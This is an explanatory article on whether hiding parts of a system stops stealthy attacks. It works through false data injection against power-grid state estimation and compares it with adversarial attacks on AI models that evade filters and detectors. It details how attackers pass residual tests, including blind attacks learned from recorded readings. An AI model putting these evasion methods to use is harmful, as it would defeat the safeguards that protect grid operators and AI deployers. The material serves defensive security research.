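# Does hiding a few model internals stop stealthy attacks on deployed AI, as hiding line reactances can in a power grid?

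## The question, and the terms from both fields

A stealthy attack changes a system's output while passing the checks meant to catch it. On a power grid, an attacker can falsify meter readings so that the control centre misjudges the state of the network. Against an artificial intelligence (AI) model, an attacker can alter an image too slightly to notice, or word a request to get past a filter, and so obtain an output the model's operator meant to prevent. Both kinds of attacker generally do better the more they know about the target, so the defender has a reason to keep some of that information secret.

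In *Using Covert Topological Information for Defense Against Malicious Attacks*, Bi and Zhang (2014) proved that a power grid operator can rule out undetected tampering with chosen parts of the grid's estimated state by hiding the exact reactances of a well-chosen set of transmission lines. (A line's reactance determines how much power flows along it for a given difference in voltage angle between its ends.) This holds even if the attacker knows everything else about the network. Hiding a few numbers can thus provide protection that would otherwise require guards or tamper-proof equipment at many meters.

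A company that deploys an AI model has far more numbers to hide than a grid operator does. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) points out that some AI companies already defend the secrecy of their models on security grounds. The question is whether hiding a small part of a model, such as some of its weights or layers, a key or a detector, can stop stealthy attacks as hiding line reactances can in a power grid.

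### How a control centre estimates the state of a grid

A grid consists of buses connected by transmission lines. A bus is a node where lines, generators or loads meet. The voltage at every bus alternates, and the voltages at different buses run slightly out of step. A bus's voltage angle measures how far its voltage is out of step with the voltage at a reference bus that engineers choose. Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, explain that meters can often read the size of a voltage directly, whereas the control centre usually has to work out the angles from power readings. Instruments that measure angles cost too much to install everywhere.

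State estimation calculates angles, which engineers call the state variables, from those noisy power readings. Control-centre staff use the estimate to anticipate possible problems. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) describes how they may raise one generator's output so that the grid would survive the failure of another.

The full equations for an alternating-current (AC) grid are nonlinear. Solving them takes a lot of computation and sometimes yields no solution, so engineers often use a linear approximation called the "DC" model, although the grid it describes still carries alternating current. In this model, the power flowing along a line equals the difference in angle between its two ends divided by the line's reactance.

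Extra meters help because they can expose a faulty reading. Suppose three buses, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle, with reactances of 1 on line A–B, 1 on line B–C and 2 on line A–C, in arbitrary units. If every line carries 50 units of power, the angle falls by 50 from A to B and by another 50 from B to C. It falls by 100 along the direct line from A to C, the same total as through B. With A as the reference, there are two unknown angles and three meters, one more than needed. If the meter on A–C breaks and shows 80, that reading implies a fall of 160 along the direct line, but the other two imply a fall of 100 through B, so no set of angles fits all three readings. The closest fit, by least squares, puts 60 on every line and misses the readings by 10, 10 and 20.

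Liu and colleagues write the general case as

z = Hx + e

where x lists the n state variables, z lists the m meter readings and e stands for the meters' random errors. The measurement matrix H has one row for each meter and converts angles into the readings that those angles should produce. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, split H into two ingredients: the topology, meaning which line joins which buses, and a number for each line that in this model is the inverse of its reactance. Anyone who knows the topology, the reactances and the positions of the meters can therefore write H down. Real networks have many spare readings. A standard 300-bus test system that Liu and colleagues used has 1,122 meters for 299 unknown angles.

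The control centre picks the state that best fits the readings and gives accurate meters more say than poor ones:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

Here W is a diagonal matrix whose entries are one divided by the variance of each meter's error. The residual is z − Hx̂, and the residual test raises an alarm when its length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the operator divides each by its standard deviation, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator can then set τ by choosing what false-alarm rate α to tolerate, such as one in twenty.

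An attack is "stealthy" if the falsified readings keep the residual at or below τ. In the triangle, an attacker who changed all three readings from 50 to 80 would cause no alarm, because the new readings fit a different set of angles perfectly. The test only checks, using H, whether the readings are consistent with one another. But to choose consistent changes, the attacker would have to know that the direct line has the same reactance as the other two lines together.

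Liu and colleagues caution that such an attacker needs the grid's current configuration, which changes often with maintenance and unplanned outages and is normally known only to the control centre. The attacker also has to reach the meters or the data they send, and an experienced operator may notice something odd. The DC model grows less accurate as networks get larger, so an attack built on it may have less effect on a big grid than calculated.

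### The parts of an AI model and the attacks on it

Most current AI models are neural networks. A network passes an input, coded as a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. Training sets the weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the number, type and arrangement of the layers. It corresponds roughly to a grid's topology, and the weights correspond roughly to its reactances.

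Many attacks on AI models use gradients. A gradient lists, for each input number, how much a chosen measure of the output would change if that number changed slightly. Anyone who holds the weights can compute it and use it to find small changes to an image that would push the model towards a wrong label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates this method to 2013, when two groups found it independently.

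The result of such a search is an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as an input that someone designs to make a machine-learning system produce an erroneous output. Most experiments also require the altered input to lie within some small distance ε of the original, so that, for instance, no pixel changes by more than ε. This limit is meant to keep the true answer the same, as when a picture of a cat still shows a cat after faint noise is added.

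Stealth is a looser idea in this field than in the grid. For images, it usually means that a person would not notice the change. Researchers set the limit ε for experiments, but in most deployed systems nobody compares the altered image with the original. Deployed systems often run other checks, such as input filters that screen requests before they reach the model and detectors that flag suspicious inputs, outputs or activity inside the network. Passing those checks is much closer to passing a residual test. Carlini and colleagues note that an altered malicious program has to evade detection and still do its harm, however different it looks. Grid operators can derive a test's threshold from a model of the meters, but the AI checks have no equally neat derivation. Vassilev and colleagues write that designers in cryptography can often prove security under stated conditions, whereas most defences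 for AI models are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work.

### How much the attacker knows

Researchers sort attacks by the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and any defences. With black-box access, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs, but knows little or nothing else. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes no-box access, where the attacker has no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. An attacker without the weights can still use methods such as query attacks, which use only the target's answers, and transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on a substitute model.

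In these terms, the hidden-reactance theorem concerns a grey-box attacker who knows the topology and most of the reactances. The closest grid equivalent of a black-box attack is a blind attack, in which the attacker has only recorded measurements. Li and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat, because grid operators protect their system data well. Someone querying an AI model can choose the inputs, but a blind attacker is limited to the conditions the grid was in during the recording, which favours the grid's defender.

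"Hiding the model" can therefore mean many things. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, lists six things a defender might withhold: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, the randomness a defence uses while running, and the ability to send queries. It recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can send queries. A defender might then reasonably count on keeping the weights, training data and randomness secret.

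### Kerckhoffs's principle and the distrust of other secrets

Security researchers start from a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 in an article on military ciphers. A cipher system must stay secure even if the enemy steals it, so only the key, which its users can change, has to be secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from this that in any security system, every secret is a place where the system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make each easy to replace. The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system."

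Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, explains the reasoning behind Kerckhoffs's principle. If a system is safe only while its design stays secret, then the design is part of the key, and replacing it after a leak means building a new system. But he thinks the principle is hard to apply outside cryptography. Airline security has dozens of secrets, held by different groups, and nobody can compress them into one key. The exact positions of land mines must stay secret, while the method for choosing them matters less. Hidden reactances seem similar to the mine positions, because Bi and Zhang published the method and only the numbers are secret, so Kerckhoffs's principle does not rule the scheme out.

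Some security researchers think the slogan against "security through obscurity" is too strong. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's information-security centre, argues that obscurity gives some protection because it makes attackers work harder, and their extra probing may expose them. Its writer, who had helped popularise the slogan, objects to relying on secrecy as the main protection. In a comment on the post, Ed Felten adds a practical reason to prefer keys, which is that a defender can calculate the odds of someone guessing a random key but not a secret design.

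Until recently, the case against obscurity rested mostly on experience. Park and Park supported it with a mathematical model in which hackers choose whether to search for flaws in open systems or in closed ones, which take more effort to examine. Honest hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell them, usually for much more money, so the extra effort deters more honest hackers than malicious ones. If there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The proof assumes that examining open systems takes no effort for at least some honest hackers, and the result may not hold if it takes everyone a little.

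That argument assumes openness helps because someone reports a flaw and someone else fixes it. A line's reactance is not a flaw, so publishing it would give honest researchers nothing to fix. Adversarial examples also fit the argument poorly, since Carlini and colleagues found that other researchers soon broke most proposed defences. The argument probably applies better to secret filter software than to secret weights. However, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that attackers did better when their substitute model and the target were either both defended or both undefended. Hiding even whether a model is defended could therefore help the defender.

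### Three tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence for an AI model may keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace the secret and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Adding the condition that the grid theorem depends on gives three questions to ask about anything a defender hides.

1. Does every successful attack need the hidden part? The grid result is strong because, for the protected state variables, the answer is yes. If some attack works without the hidden value, then keeping that value secret does not stop it, however well the defender guards it.

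2. Can the attacker learn the hidden part or do without it? Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that adds one fixed random vector to a network's output. An attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract it and read off the secret. An approximation or a substitute may also serve as well as the real thing. Cost matters here, but only if the difference is large: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes the point that a defence is no more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

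3. Can the defender replace the hidden part once it leaks? A computer can generate a new cryptographic key almost at once. New weights mean further training, with fresh testing afterwards. A line's reactance depends on its length and construction, so changing it takes either work on the line or equipment that can adjust it.

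## Theory: what hiding line reactances protects in a power grid

Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows the whole measurement matrix H can falsify a grid's estimated state without changing the residual. Their proof also shows what the attacker needs to know, and defenders hide line reactances to try to withhold some of that knowledge.

### Why consistent false readings pass the residual test

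Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the true readings z. The control centre then receives z + a. Because the estimate is a linear function of the readings, it moves from x̂ to

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWa

Now let the attacker choose a = Hc, where c is any list of n errors, one for each angle. The added term becomes (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c, which is simply c. The attack therefore shifts the estimate by exactly c, and the new residual is

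(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the residual that the true readings would have given, so the false readings pass the test whenever the true ones would have. A stricter threshold does not help, because the attack does not change the residual.

To carry this out, an attacker must know the parts of H that the attack uses and alter every meter for which Hc is not zero. There can be few such meters, because most entries of H are zero. A bus's angle affects only the flows on the lines that meet there and the power entering the grid at that bus and its neighbours. In simulations of the 300-bus test system, Liu and colleagues found that putting a chosen error into one chosen angle required altering only 10 of the 1,122 meters in most cases. The total of 1,122 matches a layout with one meter at each bus and one at each end of the system's 411 lines. In that layout, a bus with three neighbours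 affects ten meters: six on its lines, one at the bus and three at the neighbours.

An attacker who can reach only certain meters, and cannot choose which, is in a weaker position. Liu and colleagues proved that an attack always exists if the attacker can reach more than m − n meters (823 in the 300-bus system). Otherwise, whether one exists depends on which meters the attacker can reach.

Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, cite an experiment in which an attack of this kind biased the output of a state-of-the-art estimator by more than 50% without setting off an alarm.

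### What a hidden reactance does in a triangle

An example grid has three buses connected in a triangle, with bus 1 as the reference. The reactances are 0.1 on line 1–2, 0.2 on line 2–3 and 0.25 on line 1–3, in arbitrary units. A meter on each line measures the power flowing from the lower-numbered bus to the higher-numbered one.

As before, the fall in angle (reactance times flow) from bus 1 to bus 3 has to be the same by either route. So if an attacker changes the three readings by d₁₂, d₂₃ and d₁₃, the residual stays the same exactly when

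0.1 d₁₂ + 0.2 d₂₃ = 0.25 d₁₃

This is the condition a = Hc, written out for the triangle. An attacker who knows all three reactances can satisfy it in many ways. For example, changes of 0, 5 and 4 lower the estimated angle at bus 3 by 1 without changing the estimate at bus 2, and changes of 10, −5 and 0 lower the estimated angle at bus 2 by 1 without changing the estimate at bus 3.

Suppose the operator hides the reactance of line 1–2. The attacker then doesn't know the 0.1 in the equation, and can be sure of satisfying the equation only by setting d₁₂ to zero, which removes the unknown term. This leaves the estimated angle at bus 2 unchanged, so bus 2 is safe from any attack that is certain to pass. The attacker can still change the estimate at bus 3, because the changes 0, 5 and 4 don't involve the hidden line.

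Hiding only line 2–3 protects neither angle. The attacker has to leave the flow on that line unchanged, which fixes the difference between the angles at buses 2 and 3. But the attacker can still lower both angles by 1, with changes of 10, 0 and 4.

If the operator hides the reactances of lines 1–2 and 2–3, d₁₂ and d₂₃ must both be zero, and the equation then makes d₁₃ zero as well. Both angles are safe, even though the attacker still knows the reactance of line 1–3 exactly.

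Adding meters at the buses does not change this. The power entering the grid at a bus equals the total flow leaving along its lines, so the attacker can calculate matching false readings for those meters by adding up the false line flows, without needing the reactances.

The same reasoning applies to a larger grid in which every line has a meter. Each independent loop of lines gives one equation like the one above. To be certain to pass whatever the hidden values are, an attack must leave the flow unchanged on every hidden line that lies on a loop. It can therefore shift the estimated angles at the two ends of such a line only by the same amount.

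### How secret the reactance has to be

An attacker may still risk guessing a hidden reactance. Suppose the operator hides the reactance of line 1–2, which is 0.1, and the attacker guesses 0.11. To change bus 2 alone, the attacker adds 20 to the reading on line 1–2 and subtracts 11 from the reading on line 2–3, instead of the correct 10. This adds a mismatch of about 0.6 units to the residual.

If each meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the attack raises the chance of an alarm to about 9%. An attack ten times as large would set off the alarm almost every time. Hiding a reactance therefore limits how large an error an attacker can introduce without much risk of detection, and the limit depends on how accurately the attacker guesses the reactance. Liu and colleagues had already shown that an attacker with full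 knowledge of H can add extra false data within the allowance for ordinary meter errors.

An attacker may be able to guess a line's reactance well, since it depends largely on the line's length, which anyone can estimate from a map. Knowing how hidden values relate to each other can also be enough. Suppose the operator hides the reactances of lines 1–2 and 2–3, but the attacker knows that line 2–3 is built the same way and is twice as long. Changes of 10, −5 and 0 then satisfy the equation for any pair of reactances in that ratio, so the attacker can alter the angle at bus 2 without knowing either value.

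The guarantee also assumes that the attacker cannot work out the missing values from recorded readings, as attackers try to do in the blind attacks that Li and colleagues study.

### Choosing the lines to hide

The triangle suggests a general rule. If a chain of hidden lines connects the reference bus to another bus, and each of those lines lies on a loop, the attacker cannot safely change the angle at that other bus. The reference angle is zero by definition, so the error there is zero. Each hidden line forces the errors at its two ends to be equal, so the error is zero at every bus along the chain.

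Bi and Zhang describe the same condition from the attacker's side in their overview of graph methods. To shift a bus's angle, an attacker has to choose a set of lines that separates that bus from the reference bus, called a cut, and alter all the meters that measure those lines. The easiest attack uses the cut whose meters take the least effort to alter, which a computer can find quickly even in a large network. A cut is of little use to the attacker if it includes a line whose reactance is unknown. If a chain of lines with hidden reactances joins the two buses, every cut includes at least one of those lines.

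*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a survey of attacks against physical infrastructure, credits Bi and Zhang with a necessary and sufficient condition for undetectable attacks under partial knowledge. It also credits them with a cut-based method for finding the attack that requires the least knowledge of the grid.

The defender must connect the reference bus to every bus that needs protection, at the lowest total cost, using only lines whose reactances can stay secret. This is the Steiner tree problem, and the connecting lines may pass through buses that don't need protection. If only one bus needs protection, the solution is the cheapest path between it and the reference bus. If every bus does, the solution is a spanning tree, which reaches all the buses and contains no loops. In the triangle, the cheapest way to protect bus 2 would normally be to hide line 1–2. If that reactance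 were already public, the defender could hide lines 1–3 and 2–3 instead, because together they also connect bus 2 to the reference bus.

In 2014, Bi and Zhang recast the choice of hidden lines in this form and tested the method on standard networks. They also combined hidden reactances with secured meters, for cases in which either method alone would cost too much or would not work. An attacker cannot change a line's reading if its meter is tamper-proof, and cannot safely change it if the line lies on a loop and its reactance is secret. In both cases the errors at the line's two ends have to be equal, so the operator can build the tree from a mix of hidden lines and secured meters.

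Bi and Zhang proved that securing a set of meters protects the chosen angles if and only if the control centre could work out those angles from the secured meters alone. Protecting every angle therefore takes at least n secured meters, or 299 in the 300-bus system. They recommend starting with the buses that matter most, such as those serving heavily loaded or economically important areas. The order affects security even when an operator can afford to secure the whole grid, because installation takes time and a poor order can leave many angles exposed in the meantime.

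Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so known exact methods can take much longer as the network grows. For the secured-meter version, Bi and Zhang estimated that trying every combination to protect four buses in a 57-bus network would take around 90 years on an ordinary computer. An exact method based on network flows found the best answer in 3.7 seconds. A faster approximate method, which starts from a tree covering the whole network and repeatedly prunes branches that lead to no chosen bus, took 0.12 seconds. In a 118-bus network, the exact method took about five minutes and the pruning method about half a second. Computing time is therefore not much of an obstacle for networks of this size.

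All these results are for the DC model. Bi and Zhang note that in the full AC equations, a simple tree no longer describes which meters the control centre can use to work out which angles, although they think similar structures may exist. Attacks on AC estimation are also much more complicated to construct.

### Buses at the end of a single line

Suppose bus 4 is added to the triangle and connected only to bus 3, and the reactance of line 3–4 is hidden. No loop passes through the new line, so no equation restricts its flow. If an attacker adds 10 to the reading on line 3–4 and adjusts any meters at buses 3 and 4 to match, the residual stays the same whatever the reactance is. The estimated angle at bus 4 falls by 10 times the reactance, which is 1 if the hidden value is 0.1 and 3 if it is 0.3. The attacker can therefore introduce an error undetected, but doesn't know how large it is.

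Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks*, proved that an attacker can always alter the angle of a bus connected to the grid by a single line, whether or not the operator has changed the line's reactance. *Zero-Parameter-Information Data Integrity Attacks and Countermeasures in IoT-Based Smart Grid* (2021) shows that if a single line connects a group of buses to the rest of the grid, an attacker who knows no reactances can shift every angle in the group by the same amount. Hiding reactances inside the group can protect the differences between its angles, but not the differences between those angles and the ones outside. The paper also extends the attack to buses and groups connected to the rest of the grid by several lines, where the false readings must also satisfy loop equations.

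These attacks are also among those that require altering the fewest meters. When Liu and colleagues searched the 300-bus system for attacks that needed no more than four meters, an ordinary PC found one in about 110 milliseconds. In the meter layout described above, a single connecting line affects four meters, one at each end of the line and one at each of the two buses. An attack cutting across two lines would need at least six. So the four-meter attack must have used a line that was the only connection between some bus or region and the rest of the grid, and hiding the reactance of such a line gives no protection. In a 14-bus example with fewer meters, Bi and Zhang show that an attacker needs to alter only two to change the angle at bus 8, which is connected only to bus 7.

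According to the abstract of Bi and Zhang's 2014 paper, hiding line reactances can protect any set of state variables. That claim is too broad if causing an error of unknown size counts as a successful attack, as it should for most purposes. An attacker who wants to confuse the control centre may not care whether the error is 1 or 3. The mixed defence can stop such attacks, because a secured meter on the single line does protect against them.

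### When the operator changes the reactances

In the cases so far, the attacker knows which reactances are missing. Much of the later work considers an attacker who once knew them all but now has some outdated values, because the operator has changed the reactance of some lines using electronic devices installed on them. Engineers call this a moving-target defence. The algebra is nearly the same, but it now also matters whether the attacker knows which values are wrong.

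Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024) proved in *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid* that knowing which lines the operator has changed can be enough for an undetectable attack, even without knowing their new reactances. The attacker chooses errors that shift both ends of every changed line by the same amount, or by zero if one end is the reference bus. The false data then leaves the flows on those lines unchanged, so the attack doesn't depend on their reactances. In the triangle, changes of 10, 0 and 4 go undetected for this reason, even though the reactance of line 2–3 is secret. Sun and colleagues conclude that the operator also needs to keep secret which lines it has changed.

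An attacker who doesn't know the locations can still be hard to detect. In simulations of a 30-bus system, Sun and colleagues changed the reactance of one line at a time and tried 20 random attacks for each of the 41 lines, with the attacker using the old values. The probability of detection rose only slightly. One slightly wrong value adds little to the residual, as with the guess of 0.11 in the triangle. Detection improved when the attacker put larger errors into the buses at the ends of the changed line, but an operator might notice errors that large anyway.

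Their remedy is to change the reactances of a set of lines that forms a spanning tree. Every bus is then connected to the reference by a chain of changed lines, so any nonzero error affects at least one of them. Sun and colleagues add that small changes are enough, since the proof holds for changes of any size. That is true against an attacker who avoids the changed lines. But if an attacker uses the old values and accepts some risk of detection, a small change adds only a small mismatch to the residual, so larger changes are presumably better.

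The spanning tree excludes only attacks that don't alter the flow on any changed line. An attack can also alter the flow on a changed line and still satisfy the new loop equations. Zhang and colleagues worked out the minimum number of dimensions of attacks that remain. Attacks built from the old reactances form a space with n dimensions, one for each angle. A grid with l lines has l − n independent loops, and each loop imposes one equation that uses the new reactances. So at least n − (l − n) = 2n − l dimensions of old attacks still go undetected, whichever lines the operator changes and by however much.

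For the 300-bus system, with 299 unknown angles and 411 lines, this leaves at least 187 of the 299 dimensions of possible attacks. To rule out every attack built from old values, a grid would need at least twice as many lines as unknown angles. Of the 41 standard test networks that Zhang and colleagues examined, only three have more than twice as many. Every bus would also have to be connected to at least one changed line, and no bus could be connected by only a single line.

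Zhang and colleagues still see some value in the defence, because an attacker who has only the old values usually cannot tell which attacks still pass. They illustrate this with a triangle in which the operator changes lines 1–2 and 2–3. With the reactances used here, suppose line 1–2 goes from 0.1 to 0.11 and line 2–3 from 0.2 to 0.21. Only attacks that change the three readings by 10, −10 and −4, or by a multiple of all three, satisfy both the old equation and the new one. To find that combination, the attacker would have to know the ratio of the two reactance changes, which Zhang and colleagues consider almost impossible.

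But an attack becomes easy if the operator changes both lines' reactances in the same proportion. If each reactance rises by 10%, the surviving attack is 10, −5 and 0, which affects bus 2 alone and would also survive a rise of 5% or 20%. A table in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows the same effect in a network of four buses and five lines. When the operator changed both lines at bus 4 by 10%, along with one other line, two independent attacks survived. When one of the lines at bus 4 changed by 4% instead, only one survived. The operator therefore has to choose the lines carefully and change them by different proportions.

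### How many lines to hide

Protecting an entire grid requires hiding the reactances of most of its lines. A spanning tree for a network of n + 1 buses always has n lines, and Sun and colleagues calculated what share of all lines this is in five standard test systems.

| Test system | All lines | Lines in a spanning tree | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 30 buses | 41 | 29 | 70.7% |
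| 57 buses | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| 118 buses | 186 | 117 | 62.9% |
| 300 buses | 411 | 299 | 72.75% |

They also simulated an operator who picks lines at random, using 1,000 selections. When the operator protected fewer than 40% of the lines, there was always an attack that avoided all of them. Above that share, such attacks became less common. The 40% figure probably makes the defence look stronger than it is. Each protected line imposes one equation on the n errors, and fewer than n equations always leave a nonzero solution. An attack should therefore remain possible until the operator has protected at least as many lines as a spanning tree contains, however well it chooses them. Random selection should require even more, because some of the chosen lines form loops while some buses are left out.

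Sun and colleagues also report that larger systems need a higher proportion of protected lines. The table supports this only loosely, since the 118-bus system needs the smallest share of the five. The share depends on how densely the lines connect the buses, and grids with more loops need a smaller share.

Protecting only chosen angles requires hiding far fewer reactances. In the 14-bus system, no bus is more than four lines away from bus 1, the usual reference. Hiding the reactances of lines 1–5, 4–5, 4–9 and 9–14 protects the angle at bus 14, along with those at buses 4, 5 and 9 on the way. This takes four of the 20 reactances, and no selection can protect more than one angle per hidden reactance. If the chosen buses lie far apart, the operator has to hide more reactances, because the tree of hidden lines then passes through buses that did not particularly need protection.

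Bus 8 is the exception in this system, because hiding the reactance of line 7–8 would achieve nothing. To protect all 13 unknown angles, the operator would have to hide 12 reactances and secure a meter on line 7–8.

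## Simulations: grid attacks that work without the hidden values

Hiding the right reactances stops an attacker from calculating a stealthy attack, but the hidden values still affect every meter reading. An attacker who records enough readings can learn which false ones would go undetected, without learning the reactances themselves. In simulations of standard test networks, these attacks have often worked about as well as attacks that use the full measurement matrix H.

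### What ordinary readings reveal

In the triangle with reactances of 0.1 on line 1–2, 0.2 on line 2–3 and 0.25 on line 1–3, hiding the first two protects both angles from an attacker who knows only the third. Suppose the attacker can also read the meters. At one moment the three line meters read 50, 50 and 60. Later, after demand has changed, they read 30, 60 and 60. Both sets of readings satisfy the loop equation, because real power flows always do, and so does the difference between them, which is 20, −10 and 0. The attacker can calculate this difference without using any reactances. Adding it to another set of readings would lower the estimated angle at bus 2 by 2 and leave the residual unchanged.

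If the three readings are the coordinates of a point in space, all the consistent sets lie on one plane through the origin, and two sufficiently different sets determine that plane. An attacker can learn only the ratios between the reactances from it. Reactances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 would produce the same plane, but the same false data would then move bus 2 by 4 instead of 2. A blind attacker can therefore be sure of passing the test without knowing how large an error the attack causes.

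Larger grids work the same way in more dimensions. With one meter on each line, the standard 118-bus system has 186 readings and 117 unknown angles, so its consistent readings fill a 117-dimensional space inside a 186-dimensional one. Learning the whole space takes at least 117 sets of readings, and more when the meters are noisy, because noise moves the readings slightly off the space. The readings also have to vary in all 117 dimensions. If all generation and demand rose and fell in proportion, every set of readings would be a multiple of the same set, and an observer would learn only one direction in the space.

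### Attacks learned from recorded readings

*Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) compared three simulated attackers on the 14-bus and 118-bus systems. One knew H, another had 1,000 past sets of readings from every meter, and the third had 1,000 past sets from only some meters. All three designed their false data with a linear model, but the simulated control centre used the full AC equations, with its alarm set to a 4% false-alarm rate. The researchers measured the error left in the estimate after the control centre removed any readings it judged bad.

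In both networks, the two attackers who relied on recordings caused about as much error as the one who knew H. In the 118-bus system, the attacker with partial access observed about ten of the 490 meters (2%). This was a favourable case for the attacker, because the target, bus 115, has only two lines. The attacker also needed some knowledge of the local topology and meter positions to choose which readings to record. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on secret reactances, because a small leak of data from one neighbourhood can be enough to attack that neighbourhood.

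Kim and colleagues also simulated an attack that sets off the alarm on purpose. After an alarm, a control centre typically discards the most suspicious reading and estimates the state again, repeating this until the remaining readings agree. An undetectable attack on bus 115 would have required control of seven meters. The simulated attacker controlled three and chose false data that made the correct readings from the other four look faulty. Once the control centre discards those correct readings, the false ones fit. The method doesn't guarantee that all the targeted readings will be discarded, but it caused large errors in both networks, and again worked about as well with recordings as with H. The attack isn't strictly stealthy, because the data fail the first test, but it still leaves the operator with a wrong estimate that appears to have passed.

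### The least an attacker has to learn

Li and colleagues proved in September 2026 that a blind attacker can construct every stealthy attack if and only if the attacker knows which lines form the grid's loops and the relative reactances of the lines on those loops. This result applies to the DC model with a meter on every line. The proof uses the fact that a change in the readings is stealthy exactly when it satisfies all the loop equations.

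Hiding certain things therefore makes no difference. The attacker doesn't need the overall scale of the reactances, or even the separate scale of each block, a part of the grid that stays connected if any one bus fails. The attacker also doesn't need the reactance of a line on no loop, which agrees with the earlier result that hiding such a line protects nothing. Even the network diagram can be wrong if its loops are right, because two diagrams with the same loops allow the same attacks. For instance, it doesn't matter which bus of the triangle a dead-end line is attached to.

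The theorem concerns the complete set of attacks. An attacker who wants only one can find it with less information, as the two sets of readings in the triangle show.

Li and colleagues then tested how well a blind attacker could recover the loop equations from noisy data. For the 118-bus system, they used 186 sets of line-flow readings and added noise of 1% to 10% of each line's typical flow, with 20 trials at each noise level. They scored the result by how closely the space spanned by the recovered equations aligned with the true one. The alignment stayed above 99% up to about 6% noise. At 10% noise, it fell to about 91%, while four earlier methods scored between 84.5% and 87.3%. A space chosen at random would score about 37% on average.

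An alignment of 91% doesn't mean that 91% of attacks pass. An imperfect estimate, like a guessed reactance, still limits how large an error the attacker can introduce. Knowing the topology removed most of this limit, since an attacker who was given the correct loops and had to learn only the reactance ratios kept the alignment at essentially 100% throughout. Hiding which lines exist may therefore protect better against a blind attacker than hiding their reactances.

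### The full AC equations

Blind attacks are harder to construct against the AC model, in which the readings determine the size of each voltage as well as its angle. The loop condition is now that the ratios of the voltages at the two ends of each line must multiply to one around every loop. Li and colleagues proved that these conditions again describe all the stealthy attacks. When they supplied the topology, they could fit the conditions from readings without any line parameters. They found no workable way to identify the loops from AC readings alone and left that problem open.

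An attacker may not need a solution to it. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, trained a neural network on 1,440 past sets of AC readings. They built the general form of the AC equations into it but gave it none of the grid's parameters. They tested the resulting attacks on six grids of 14 to 200 buses, using a residual test that untampered readings should pass 95% of the time. When they made the attacks 30 times larger, the share that passed fell only from 97% to 92.4%.

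Xiao and Weng also proved that attacks of any size would pass if the attacker's model reproduced every past reading exactly, noise included. No real model would do that, so the simulations are better evidence than the theorem. In the simulations, fewer attacks passed as the training data shrank towards 144 sets of readings. In the 14-bus system, the pass rate dropped sharply once the attacker could alter fewer than a certain number of meters. Knowing which buses were neighbours made training much faster for large networks but raised the pass rate only slightly.

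### Attackers with partial knowledge

Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad (2012), in *False Data Injection Attacks with Incomplete Information Against Smart Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows only part of the grid's model needs exact reactances only for the lines of one cut. Shifting every voltage angle on one side of the cut by the same amount leaves the flows on all other lines unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need those lines' reactances. Bi and Zhang's defence ensures that every cut around a protected bus includes a line whose reactance the attacker doesn't know.

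It is more worrying for that defence that attackers who knew no cut exactly, and had only a rough idea of each line's value, still usually escaped detection. In a 118-bus simulation with 1,000 samples of meter noise, the alarm went off for 3.5% of attacks, compared with 2.5% of readings with no attack. Rahman and Mohsenian-Rad then simulated 20 scenarios in which the attacker's estimates of line values could be off by up to 20% either way. The chance of detection stayed below 10% in 19 of them.

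These figures probably overstate an attacker's chances. The simulated attacker could choose which angles to shift, so it could rely on the lines it knew best. An attacker who wanted to mislead the operator about one particular bus would have less choice. Stronger attacks were also more likely to be detected.

*Targeted* attacks are possible without knowing any line values if the attacker has better data. Du, Pierrou and Wang (2021), in *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters*, simulated an attack on bus 15 of a 39-bus system. The attacker knew which two buses were connected to bus 15 and had five minutes of readings from phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly, at all three buses. Random changes in demand make the angles fluctuate in a pattern that depends on the lines' parameters. From these fluctuations, the simulated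 attacker estimated the parameters of the two lines at bus 15 with errors of about 13% and 4%.

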